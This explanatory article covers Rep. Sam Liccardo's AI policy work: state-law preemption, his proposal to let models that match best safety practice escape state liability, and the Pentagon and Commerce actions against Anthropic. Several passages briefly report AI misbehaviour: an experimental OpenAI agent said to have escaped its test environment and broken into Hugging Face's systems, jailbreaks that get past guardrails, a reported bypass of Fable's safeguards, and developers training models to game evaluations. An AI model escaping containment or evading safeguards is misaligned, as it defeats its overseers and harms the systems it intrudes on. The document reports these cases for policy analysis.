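# Sam Liccardo on artificial intelligence policy

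## Liccardo's role in Congress and the dispute over state AI laws

Sam Liccardo is a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives for California's 16th district, in Silicon Valley. He was mayor of San Jose, the region's largest city, from 2015 to early 2023, and joined Congress in January 2025. His main idea on artificial intelligence is that developers should be able to earn protection from state law by matching the safest practice in their industry. He has also challenged the Trump administration's treatment of the AI company Anthropic and written bills on data centers and job training.

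Liccardo won a crowded race to succeed Anna Eshoo, who had been one of the technology industry's most vocal advocates in Congress. He told Axios (2025) that he has "about half of Silicon Valley" in his district. The district includes Mountain View, where Google has its headquarters, as well as parts of San Jose and several wealthy suburbs. On November 3, 2026, he won a second term with 77% of the vote, in an election that also gave Democrats the House majority, as Pulcrano reported in *Liccardo Sees Opportunities for Bipartisanship, Hacking Risks to Financial System* (2026).

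Liccardo sits on the House Financial Services Committee and its Subcommittee on Digital Assets, Financial Technology and Artificial Intelligence. He therefore has a direct say over AI in banking and payments, but much less over general AI safety law, because the main bill on that subject went instead to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee.

### The 2025 innovation agenda

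Liccardo's first large project in Congress was trying to repair his party's relations with the technology industry. On July 16, 2025, he published an op-ed in the Mercury News, San Jose's daily paper, arguing that Democrats needed an innovation agenda to win back the region's tech leaders. Rep. Sam Liccardo's office, in *ICYMI in The Mercury News* (2025), described him as leading a group of "pragmatic, pro-innovation members of Congress" that would write one. The group was a working group of the New Democrat Coalition, the caucus of centrist House Democrats, and released its agenda eight days after the op-ed. According to the New Democrat Coalition (2025), Liccardo led the work with Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, chair of the coalition's AI task force, and Brittany Pettersen of Colorado, chair of its digital assets task force.

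His case was partly electoral. He told Axios that tech leaders had said Democrats were the party of innovation under Presidents Clinton and Obama but had since lost their way. They complained of too much regulation, and of legislators who wrote rules before they understood the technology. Liccardo also saw an opportunity for Democrats in Trump's record. In Axios' *Moderate Dems roll out AI strategy* (2025), he called Trump's "the most anti-innovation administration in American history", citing its policies on immigration, tariffs and research funding. The evidence that Democrats had lost support in the industry was mostly what people there had told him, and he conceded that his own district "remains blue", so it is hard to tell how much support had moved.

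The agenda would mainly regulate what people do with AI models rather than how companies build them. The New Democrat Coalition rejected "licensing and registration mandates" and asked Congress to define bad outcomes, penalize misuse such as fraud and invasions of privacy, and add rules step by step as it learns. The coalition allowed case-by-case exceptions for models that might be dangerous in themselves, and gave artificial general intelligence as its example. The exceptions matter because a penalty after the fact is a poor remedy for a catastrophe. The coalition did not explain who would decide which models qualified or what would then happen to them.

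The other, more conventional AI planks include federal money for university computing, voluntary testing of models before release, and a warning against rules that only the largest companies could afford to follow. On privacy, the coalition wanted a national consumer privacy law, protections for children online, and incentives to adopt encryption that a quantum computer could not break. Its governance planks have more to do with Trump than with technology. They call for obeying court orders, keeping the Federal Reserve and other agencies independent, using Congress's power over spending to conduct oversight, and modernizing the government's computer systems.

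A version of Sam Liccardo's *An Innovation Agenda* (2025) on his campaign site, marked as a draft, is blunter in places than the coalition's text. Its AI section opens with the slogan "Regulate outcomes, not processes" and calls for federal standards that avoid "conflicting mandates between state laws". The coalition's text keeps the "uniform federal standards" but omits the mention of state laws. The draft and a meeting Liccardo arranged that same week therefore show his own position more clearly. At the meeting, first-term members of both parties and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, discussed incentives for companies that follow best practices, together with a federal standard that would displace state rules. Liccardo included both in his 2026 proposal for a federal "referee" of AI safety.

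In the Axios interview, Liccardo said Congress might need to create an agency with the authority and flexibility to keep up with the technology. This goes further than the agenda, which mentions only "non-regulatory" government bodies.

### What the states and Washington are fighting over

Under federal preemption, federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a whole subject. A federal statute can set a floor, which lets states impose stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. Nearly all the bitter arguments over AI preemption concern proposals for a ceiling.

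A safe harbor is more limited than ordinary preemption. It protects a company from liability only if the company meets stated conditions, while ordinary preemption blocks a state rule for all developers, careful or not.

The models at issue are mainly frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Legislators need a measurable definition, so they base it on the computing power used in training, the developer's revenue, or both. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, evaluates these models. It also writes guidelines and voluntary standards, but it is not a regulator.

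### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans put a two-sentence provision in H.R. 1, the "One Big Beautiful Bill Act", a tax and spending bill of more than 1,100 pages. According to IVN's *California Lawmakers Push Back on Federal AI Regulation Ban*, the provision would have stopped states, cities and counties from passing or enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems" until 2035.

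The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214, with one member voting present. The House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of May 21, 2025* (2025) lists 212 Democrats against and none in favor, and the Washington Examiner's *The five House Republicans who didn't vote for Trump's 'big, beautiful bill'* (2025) confirms that every House Democrat voted no. Liccardo therefore voted against the bill that carried the moratorium. His vote is weak evidence of his view of the moratorium, since Democrats had many other reasons to oppose the bill.

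Two weeks later Doris Matsui, a Democrat from Sacramento, led a group of California colleagues in a letter asking the Senate to take the provision out. Her office's announcement, *Matsui Leads CA Colleagues in Opposing AI Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* (2025), gives their reasoning. They objected that Congress would be removing state protections without offering federal ones, and that the words "automated decision systems" could cover almost any computer processing. They also objected that states could not set special conditions even for the AI that their own schools and agencies buy. House Republicans had added an exception for state laws with criminal penalties, which the group thought made matters worse because it would push states toward prosecution where a fine or a civil suit would do. The announcement names no signatory besides Matsui, and the public record does not otherwise make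 clear what Liccardo thought of the moratorium at the time.

The Senate struck the provision by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025.

### SB 53 and Trump's order

In September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the moratorium would have prevented. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill, Meta called it a positive step, and OpenAI welcomed it as a path toward "harmonization with the federal government". California has passed 42 laws on AI in a decade, more than any other state, according to a Stanford count that KQED cited in *Trump's AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates*.

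That autumn Republicans tried to revive the moratorium in the annual defense bill. Matsui organized another letter, this one with a full list of signers, which her office published on November 26 (Rep. Doris Matsui's office, 2025). About 80 House Democrats signed, including Nancy Pelosi as well as Ro Khanna and Kevin Mullin, whose districts adjoin Liccardo's. Liccardo did not sign, which fits his stated preference for a single national standard, but this is weak evidence because members skip letters for many reasons.

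The attempt failed, and the White House turned to an executive order instead (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*). Trump signed it on December 11, 2025. He told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy, tied some federal funding to states' not enforcing such laws, and asked his advisers to draft a national framework for Congress (Jungwirth and Ceja Cardenas, *Federal Executive Order on State Artificial Intelligence Lawmaking*, 2025). The order "does not itself preempt state laws" (VanDruff and Gorecki, *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws*, 2025). SB 53 and the other state laws therefore remained law, but states that enforce them now risk federal lawsuits and the loss of grants.

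Liccardo's position lies between Trump's and Matsui's. A spokesperson told San José Spotlight in 2026 that he wants a federal framework on transparency, child safety and "agentic risk management" (the control of AI systems that act on their own) as a "precondition to federal preemption". He considers such a framework better than a patchwork of 50 state schemes. Trump also objects to the patchwork, but he set out to weaken the state laws before any federal replacement existed, whereas Liccardo would put the replacement first.

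Some of his critics think the difference is too small. San José Spotlight covered the question because a super PAC called Leading the Future had endorsed him. The group wants AI rules made in Washington rather than in the states, and it launched with more than $100 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. A coalition of child safety and watchdog groups asked Liccardo to refuse the endorsement. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, one of the signatories, argued that preemption amounts to deregulation in practice. Liccardo did not say whether he would refuse. Campaign records showed that the group had given no money to him or to the independent committee that supports him, and Khanna, who takes no PAC money, defended him as someone who "has led on AI safety". The endorsement suggests that the industry's largest political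 fund finds Liccardo acceptable, but it is not evidence that the fund shares his conditions.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Trahan had signed Matsui's November letter, but the draft would still bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use and deploy them. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, the draft would preempt a California law that makes developers post summaries of their training data, and part of another on labeling AI-generated content. Trahan's office said in a document that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois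 would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the new national standards.

In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks and submit to checks twice a year by auditors licensed through CAISI. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. NetChoice, a trade group for tech companies, liked the general effort but objected to the "aggressive auditing regime".

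The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23, is narrower. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presented it as one part of the larger framework in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). PRIA's *FRONTIER Act*, a summary by a policy-tracking service, lists only three subjects on which states could place no new obligations on developers: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules for users and deployers, their protections for minors, and their control over what they buy. The three subjects are the core of SB 53, and on them the bill would set a ceiling as well as the national floor that PRIA describes.

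The definitions also changed. A frontier model is trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A "large" developer needs only $50 million in revenue over three years but must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI development, so the bill would cover a well-funded laboratory with very little revenue. Large developers would face yearly audits, and the very largest would need an audit by a licensed auditor every six months. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously harming people on a mass scale, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. That power is stronger than anything in Liccardo's 2025 agenda, though the bill follows the agenda on licensing by requiring licenses for auditors but not for models.

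Carson's group softened a little, as the title of ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) indicates.

Liccardo was not among the bill's six sponsors listed in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) in September 2026. He also did not sign the September 16 letter in which Trahan, Obernolte and eight others urged House leaders to act immediately, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. That same week, however, he appeared on a panel with Obernolte and OpenAI's Chris Lehane, and in November he told Pulcrano that he had been talking to the bill's two authors "for a while about it". In that interview he worried about cyberattacks using AI, which he expected to disrupt the financial system, and he hoped Congress and the president would act "before it becomes catastrophic".

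Liccardo joined the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus when it formed on November 19, 2026. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026), from Rep. George Whitesides's office, names him among 26 founding members, who serve alongside three co-chairs. Seven of the 26 are Republicans, including Obernolte. The founders were reacting in part to an incident in July, when an experimental OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They plan to endorse bills and hold briefings after serious incidents. They also want to give members outside the committees of jurisdiction, such as Liccardo, a way to take part in AI legislation.

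However, a caucus cannot advance a bill. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The FRONTIER Act was still in the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan. If it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

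## The proposal to let safer AI models escape state liability

Liccardo thinks AI developers should have to earn federal preemption, one model and one category of risk at a time. He proposed two versions of this idea in the spring of 2026. In both, a developer that matched the industry's best safety practice would be exempt from some state law, but each version would have a different body judge whether the developer had done so.

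### From an expert panel to CAISI

In March 2026 Liccardo told Benjamin Guggenheim of WP Intelligence, the Washington Post's subscription service for professionals, that Congress was incapable of regulating AI. Citing its record on Section 230, the law that shields internet companies from liability for what their users post, he joked that Congress "should get around to it in the next couple decades".

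Liccardo was circulating a draft bill that would have an independent body of experts, appointed through a bipartisan process, set AI standards. The first standards would cover AI in housing, insurance and banking, which fall under his own committee, Financial Services. A court could consult the standards when deciding whether a company had been negligent. A company that showed it followed the experts' best practices could also earn preemption from differing state AI laws.

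The negligence part is fairly modest. Courts already consider industry custom when deciding what reasonable care requires, and an injured customer could still argue that the company fell short. Preemption goes much further because the state rule would no longer apply.

By May, Liccardo had changed the plan. In *AI doesn’t need a regulator. It needs a referee* (2026), an article for the Washington Post, he gave the job to CAISI and extended it from finance to frontier models in general. He did not explain the switch. Part of the appeal is probably that CAISI already evaluates models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, although the companies take part voluntarily (Wendler, Bordelon and colleagues, *Congress set to unveil AI draft that would preempt state laws*, 2026). The drawback is that CAISI is less independent, because it is part of the Commerce Department.

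Liccardo wrote that he was "introducing a bill" but gave no name or number. The Almanac (2026), which interviewed him four days later, still called it proposed legislation. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, did not include the bill at the start of August, though it listed him as a sponsor of the Spot the Fakes Act, which would require labels in the metadata of AI-generated content. With no introduced text available, his article and interviews are the only sources on the referee proposal, and they omit several details that would determine how it works.

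### How a model would earn protection

In Liccardo's terms, a regulator writes safety rules in advance and keeps a product off the market until it complies. A referee decides which of the products already competing are safest and uses those as the standard for the rest.

CAISI would define a category of risk, such as cybersecurity, human safety or privacy. It would determine the best current practice in that category and name the frontier models that had achieved it. Those models would get a safe harbor from liability under state law, but only for that category. As developers improved, CAISI would raise the standard, and a model that no longer met it would presumably lose its protection.

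In a hypothetical example, three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each have one frontier model. CAISI scores each model from 0 to 100 on how well it resists use by hackers and how well it protects personal data, then sets the bar for each measure at the highest score.

| Developer | Cybersecurity, year 1 (bar: 90) | Cybersecurity, year 2 (bar: 95) | Privacy, year 1 (bar: 85) | Privacy, year 2 (bar: 85) |
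|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 90, protected | 95, protected | 60, exposed | 60, exposed |
| Birch | 70, exposed | 80, exposed | 85, protected | 85, protected |
| Cedar | 90, protected | 90, exposed | 70, exposed | 85, protected |

In year 1, the victim of a hack that used Cedar's model could not hold Cedar liable under state law, but a person whose data the model leaked could. In year 2, the reverse was true. Cedar lost its protection against hacking claims because Alder improved, even though Cedar's model was no easier to misuse than before. This is the competition Liccardo wants, since Alder made its own model safer and also took away a rival's legal advantage. Birch, however, gained ten points on cybersecurity but no added protection. A developer as far behind as Birch might decide that catching up is not worth the money.

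The example uses scores for simplicity. Liccardo wrote of both best practices and the safest products, but a company may follow every recommended procedure and still release a dangerous model. He also left open whether a model would be judged by the standard in place at its release, at the time of the harm or at the time of the lawsuit. Developers would care a great deal about that, because it is hard to plan around a safe harbor they could lose after release. A long grace period would solve their problem, but it would also protect models that had fallen behind the standard.

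### The case for a referee

"We can't regulate it," Liccardo wrote of AI, meaning that conventional safety rules will not contain its risks. Developers cannot fully explain why a neural network produces a given output (the interpretability problem), which limits what testing can establish. They can reduce some risks by changing the training data or the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), but they cannot predict every result. Even if a regulator required guardrails to stop an AI agent from emptying millions of bank accounts, a skilled criminal could "jailbreak" the model, or get it to ignore them, and an agent could also do damage on its own. For these reasons, Liccardo doubted that federal versions of California's disclosure rules should reassure anyone much, though he called them good first steps.

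Liccardo also argues that a fixed standard goes out of date quickly, while one based on the best current models changes as they do. He thinks every "hyper-scaler", his word here for the leading AI developers, wants above all to crush its competitors and avoid liability. An exemption from the laws of 50 states would serve both aims. He expects states to keep getting tougher on these companies, which would make the exemption more valuable.

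The proposal therefore depends on strong state laws, because CAISI would have little to offer if Congress preempted them outright. This may help explain why Liccardo had balked at the preemption in the Great American AI Act draft. Wendler and colleagues, who reported his reluctance, did not give his reasons, though they counted him among the moderates eager for a bipartisan deal.

The strength of the incentive would depend on what "liability under state law" covers. Laws such as SB 53 mainly require disclosure, so an exemption from AI statutes alone might not be worth much to a developer that already publishes its safety plans. Ordinary negligence and product liability suits could cost developers far more. Liccardo's wording seems to include those suits, which would make the exemption valuable enough to change developers' behavior but would also take the most legal recourse away from people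 who are harmed.

### Problems with the plan

Liccardo's doubts about testing apply to his own proposal. If tests cannot show that a model is safe, CAISI cannot be sure that it has picked the safest one. A reasonable partial answer is that ranking models is easier than certifying them, since CAISI could find that one model resists more attacks than another without knowing how either would behave in every situation. But a ranking based on known attacks is a poor guide to new ones, and companies with lawsuits at stake would have a strong incentive to train their models for the test. Judging companies' procedures instead would avoid some of these problems, but it would fit poorly with the slogan in Liccardo's 2025 draft agenda, "Regulate outcomes, not processes".

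Another weakness of a relative standard is that the safest model available may still be unsafe. Liccardo gave the spread of blueprints for biological weapons as an example of a catastrophic risk. If every leading model could provide such blueprints, the one that made them slightly harder to obtain would still earn protection. The others would also stay on the market, since the only penalty he described for failing is continued exposure to state law. A minimum qualifying score would help, but he did not propose one. The power to suspend dangerous models in the July 2026 FRONTIER Act could serve a similar purpose if Congress passed both measures.

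Liccardo proposed no federal right to sue in place of the state one, which leaves unclear who would compensate people harmed by a protected model. He did say that companies using AI, such as banks, drug makers and mutual fund managers, would still answer to their existing federal regulators whatever tools they used. This is a safeguard for people who encounter the model through a regulated company. It does less for someone injured by a chatbot at home, and a regulator's action against a bank does not necessarily repay its customers.

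Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had already proposed a conditional safe harbor with clearer limits in the RISE Act of 2025. The bill would protect developers from lawsuits if they disclosed their training data and evaluation methods, according to VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. They would lose the protection if they acted recklessly, and it would not cover non-professional use. Doctors and lawyers would remain liable to their own patients and clients. Liccardo's condition is more demanding, because a developer has to match the best in the industry rather than just disclose information. But he mentioned no exception for recklessness, which seems a serious gap in a plan meant to reward care.

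Liccardo's proposal would let CAISI, an office within the Trump administration, decide which companies escape state lawsuits, even though he distrusts that administration. In the same article, he mocked its "whiplash-inducing" approach to AI, including the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's model from its computers while the National Security Agency installed it. He wrote that any bill must give CAISI strong whistleblower protections and firewalls against political influence, "particularly under this administration", but he did not say how the firewalls would work. The bipartisan panel in his March draft partly addressed the concern about political influence.

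Other bills would not provide the missing independence either. Under the Great American AI Act draft, the Commerce Secretary would appoint CAISI's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). According to Steptoe's summary, the FRONTIER Act would give its main powers to an under secretary whom the Commerce Secretary would also appoint. A fixed term for the director and published test results would make favoritism harder. Without such safeguards, a company on bad terms with the White House would have good reason to doubt a finding that its model was second best.

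CAISI would also need many more people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a different plan, in which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and concludes that this requirement binds only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep pace with new models. Under Liccardo's plan, CAISI would have to compare every model in every category and repeat the comparisons whenever practice improved. The Great American AI Act draft would authorize $300 million for CAISI over three years, but Liccardo gave no budget for his plan. The institute also saw liability for severe harms, without a blanket safe harbor, as the backstop for its framework. Liccardo's safe harbor is conditional, but it would remove that backstop for the models that pass.

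### Earned preemption and a three-year ban compared

The three-year ban in the Great American AI Act draft would protect all developers, careful or not, although the largest would take on federal duties in exchange. Under earned preemption, state laws would stay in force, and only models that met CAISI's bar would be exempt. This protection would have no set end date, but a developer could lose it as soon as a rival improved.

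Liccardo's proposal answers part of the main complaint about the draft. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption meant it would do more harm than good as written. Liccardo's version would let states keep legislating, and a careless developer would gain nothing from it.

His plan could, however, be harsher on injured people than the draft. The draft would preserve general state laws, "common law remedies" and state rules on how people use AI, according to a summary that The Hill quoted. A family could therefore still sue a developer for ordinary negligence while the ban was in force. Read literally, Liccardo's safe harbor would block that suit if the model had qualified in the relevant category.

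His plan also would not deliver much uniformity. In the invented example, no developer is protected in both categories in either year, so all three would still have to follow 50 states' rules in at least one category. In April, his office had told San José Spotlight that federal rules on transparency, child safety and the risks of AI agents should come before preemption. The two positions are compatible if Congress first sets duties for everyone and then lets the safest models earn an exemption. But the referee plan, as he described it in May, included no federal duties, and he did not make it conditional on the rules his office had listed.

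### The Leading the Future endorsement

Liccardo's position on preemption attracted more suspicion after the super PAC Leading the Future endorsed him in April 2026. On April 15, The Tech Oversight Project (2026) and 13 other groups, including Common Cause, sent him a letter asking him to refuse the endorsement. They also sent the letter to four other House Democrats: Yvette Clarke, Josh Gottheimer, Jimmy Gomez and Suhas Subramanyam.

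Much of the letter was about the super PAC's donors, whom the coalition described as Trump's allies. On policy, the coalition argued that preemption would strip away safeguards for children, creators and consumers while "concentrating regulatory authority in Trump's hands". The coalition did not distinguish between blanket and earned preemption, so it missed what is distinctive about Liccardo's idea. But its objection about Trump applies well to the version Liccardo published five weeks later, because CAISI's findings would determine who escapes state law.

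Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy told San José Spotlight that no one should be advocating "the most relaxed possible federal standard". Liccardo's standard would at least aim at the strictest current practice, though no company would have to meet it. Liccardo's office replied by stating its preconditions for preemption and said it did not expect him to receive any money from the group. Khanna defended Liccardo, blaming the wider role of money in politics and pointing to his own bill to ban super PACs.

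A Liccardo campaign staffer learned of the endorsement from a reporter, then texted the super PAC that the campaign was fine with it but did not want financial support, The Information later reported in *How One Silicon Valley Congressman is Trying Get AI Mega Money Out*, published in June.

Super PACs cannot legally donate to candidates, so the absence of donations from Leading the Future in the April campaign records is little reassurance. They influence races by buying advertisements, so a better test is whether the group spent money on Liccardo's behalf. In June he told The Information that it was "not spending money in my race", and that nobody could therefore say he was doing its bidding.

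His statement does not cover the rest of the campaign, and spending can also come through affiliates. A spokesperson for Representative Hoyle of Oregon, another Democrat the group endorsed, said there were "no finances to necessarily reject". Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future — then backtracked* reported that an affiliated super PAC had spent $292,419 on ads supporting her. There is no evidence of similar spending for Liccardo, who had little need for it because his seat was safe.

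He does take smaller sums from the industry. Innovation for Good, a PAC he set up to connect Democrats in competitive districts with Silicon Valley donors, accepts up to $5,000 from individuals, including employees of Google, Oracle and OpenAI. By June the PAC and his fundraisers had raised about $1.1 million for other candidates. He objects to the huge AI super PACs mostly because he thinks they alienate voters. The endorsement and these donations are weak evidence that the industry shaped his plan, because he had been discussing rewarding best practice and setting a single federal standard since July 2025.

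### AI hacking and the financial system

In November 2026, Pulcrano asked Liccardo about a recent cryptocurrency theft worth billions of dollars, reportedly carried out by state actors. Liccardo answered more broadly that "cyberhacking alone from AI" would have "hugely disruptive impacts" on finance and the economy. He called the FRONTIER Act the largest of the House bills that might help, but did not endorse it.

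The referee proposal would only partly address attacks of this kind. A cybersecurity category would encourage American developers to make their models harder to misuse, which would benefit banks. But the incentive only affects companies that fear being sued in American states. A hostile government can use its own model, or one from a developer that state courts can't reach. The FRONTIER Act has a similar limit, although its incident reports could at least alert the government when an American model was involved in an attack.

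## Challenges to federal action against Anthropic, and talks with China

The Trump administration acted against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, twice in the first half of 2026, and Liccardo challenged both actions. In March he tried to bar federal agencies from punishing AI developers that limit how customers use their products. In June he and three colleagues asked the Commerce Department why it had effectively forced two of Anthropic's newest models offline.

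### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was willing to sell Claude to the military but wanted guardrails against mass surveillance of US citizens and against fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon wanted the company to drop these limits. In Liccardo's paraphrase, the Pentagon publicly responded to the concerns behind them by saying it would follow the law.

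Officials threatened to label the company a supply chain risk, which Liccardo said would keep every other federal agency from buying its software. They also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president compel companies to accept and prioritize contracts needed for national defense. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the label implies that Claude is too risky for the government to buy, while the act is meant for things essential to the military.

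The Pentagon never invoked the act in the standoff, according to Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026). Four senators with senior roles on defense, Republicans Roger Wicker and Mitch McConnell and Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, privately urged both sides to settle and asked the Pentagon to extend its deadline, but it refused. Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered all federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products over six months.

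### The amendment of March 4

The Defense Production Act falls under the House Financial Services Committee, so Liccardo could respond almost at once. On March 2 he announced an amendment to a bill to modernize and renew the act, which was due to expire on September 30. The committee debated the bill on March 4. His amendment would stop agencies from retaliating against developers of "high-risk technologies" who limit the use of their products to reduce the risk to US citizens. In the announcement, the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Silicon Valley Legislator Previews Congressional Action in Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute* (2026), he named "supply chain risk" labels and orders under the act as the two methods of retaliation he had in mind.

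As described, the amendment would have protected a company in Anthropic's position, but it would have been hard to enforce. An agency's order to drop a supplier may look the same whether the agency has good reasons or is punishing the company, so someone would have to establish the motive. The reference to US citizens also fits Anthropic's limit on domestic surveillance better than its limit on autonomous weapons, which the military would mostly use abroad. Liccardo could reply that a weapon outside human control also endangers American troops.

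The committee rejected the amendment 25–16 along party lines. Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, spoke for it, as did Sean Casten and Bill Foster of Illinois.

### Liccardo's case against punishing a supplier

In his speech, which his office published in full in *Rep. Sam Liccardo Forces Vote on Pentagon’s Misguided AI Posture* (2026), Liccardo accepted that the government may ignore a supplier's warnings or buy from another company. He objected that Anthropic's people were "being punished for seeking guardrails." This distinction is sensible because losing a contract is an ordinary business risk, but under a government-wide ban a company also loses customers who had no part in the dispute.

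He compared Anthropic to a company that builds a fighter jet and tells the pilot when to use the brakes. The comparison fits autonomous weapons fairly well, because the maker of a model may know better than the buyer how often it fails. It fits surveillance less well, because Claude might be very good at surveillance, and Anthropic has no special expertise on the legal and political question of whether the government should do it at all.

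Liccardo answered that the law gives no guidance either, saying of the Pentagon's promise to follow it, "There is no law." Taken literally, this is wrong, since the Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches applies whatever software the government uses, and the Pentagon has its own guidelines for autonomous weapons. His announcement two days earlier made the more defensible claim that Congress had not "meaningfully legislated in this space." Existing surveillance law dates largely from a time when agencies needed people to read what they collected, and AI models remove that practical limit.

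He did not expect Congress to catch up soon. He said Americans had waited three decades for a data privacy statute and better protection of children online, and that the majority's only response on AI had been to propose a moratorium on state laws. He also cited a Gallup survey in which 79% of Republicans and 89% of Democrats wanted the government to maintain AI safety rules even if that slowed development. The survey shows broad support for safety rules, but not what voters think about military contracts.

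Liccardo told the committee that "agentic misalignment" would soon be a household term. The phrase refers to AI agents acting against their operators' intentions, and he said every AI researcher and engineer he spoke with in Silicon Valley was thinking about it. He then warned about misuse, which is a different danger. Misuse, such as a government using Claude to spy on its citizens, involves a model that does what it is told. Because a misaligned agent does not, even a sincere promise to follow the law would not be enough to control a weapon that relied on one. Liccardo did not make this argument, though it is probably the best reason for Anthropic's limit on weapons.

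Liccardo cited the 1952 steel seizure case as precedent. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's attempt to take over the nation's steel mills during the Korean War. The case helps Anthropic less than it might seem, because Truman lost for lack of congressional authorization, whereas a president who uses the Defense Production Act relies on a power that Congress granted. It is more useful as a reason for Congress to write limits into the act, because a president's legal position is weakest when he defies a statute. The committee's bill already restricted the act's powers over contracts to declared national emergencies. Liccardo praised that change and presented his amendment as another narrow limit.

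Liccardo told the committee that the Pentagon had threatened to use Anthropic's software for six months without paying and had "invoked" the act. The second claim was overstated. Axios reported that officials had only raised the act as a possibility, and the introduction to his own transcript describes a threat to invoke it.

Liccardo also warned that nobody can build trustworthy AI "in a climate of fear." The fear that one dispute causes across an industry is hard to measure, but a developer that sees a competitor lose government business over a safety limit has an obvious reason to keep quiet about its own doubts. If it did, the government would know less about the models it buys.

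### The Republican objections

Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, called the amendment "out of place" in a law that usually has support from both parties. He said Congress had not yet worked out what to do about AI and should not "jam it into this amendment." He had a point about the choice of bill, because agencies get their power to exclude risky suppliers mainly from procurement law. Only the threat to compel Anthropic involved the act the committee was rewriting.

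The committee's chairman, French Hill of Arkansas, said the act was for managing scarcity, and he worried about "undercutting all government authority." He argued that defense procurement will always include uses that someone objects to, and that this does not make the government "retaliatory or punitive." His argument is a good defense of buying from another company, which Liccardo had already conceded, but it does not explain why a disagreement about two military uses should stop a civilian agency from using Claude to summarize documents. The National Security Agency's adoption of Anthropic's model, which Liccardo noted in May, also weakened the security rationale.

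Hill and Davidson said they wanted to keep working with Liccardo and other Democrats on AI. The renewal bill, *To modernize and reauthorize the Defense Production Act of 1950* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), went to the full House on April 15. In June, Davidson proposed adding a version of it to the annual defense bill through his *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Senate Democrats had been in preliminary talks in early March about a broader measure on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

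### The export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic's next conflict with the administration was about hacking. Its Mythos model is very good at finding security holes in code, and in April the company said it would give access only to a small group of partners. In June, Anthropic released Fable, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards against hacking, to the public. Within days, on June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5.

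Export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order affected far more than sales abroad. Anthropic could not easily tell foreign users from American ones at scale, and it disabled both models for everyone, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

The government gave no official public explanation at first. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that the order relied on its powers over technology that a foreign military or spy agency might obtain, according to Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*. Amazon had warned officials that its researchers had found a possible way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic thought this warning had triggered the order, but disputed how serious the problem was. Officials had already considered export controls once, after Anthropic gave a South Korean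 telecommunications company access to Mythos, but held off when Anthropic withdrew that access. The Washington Examiner's later report, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), instead linked the restrictions to a hacking incident connected with China. These accounts could all be partly true, but they would justify different remedies. For example, Anthropic could fix a faulty safeguard but could do little about a foreign government's general interest in its models.

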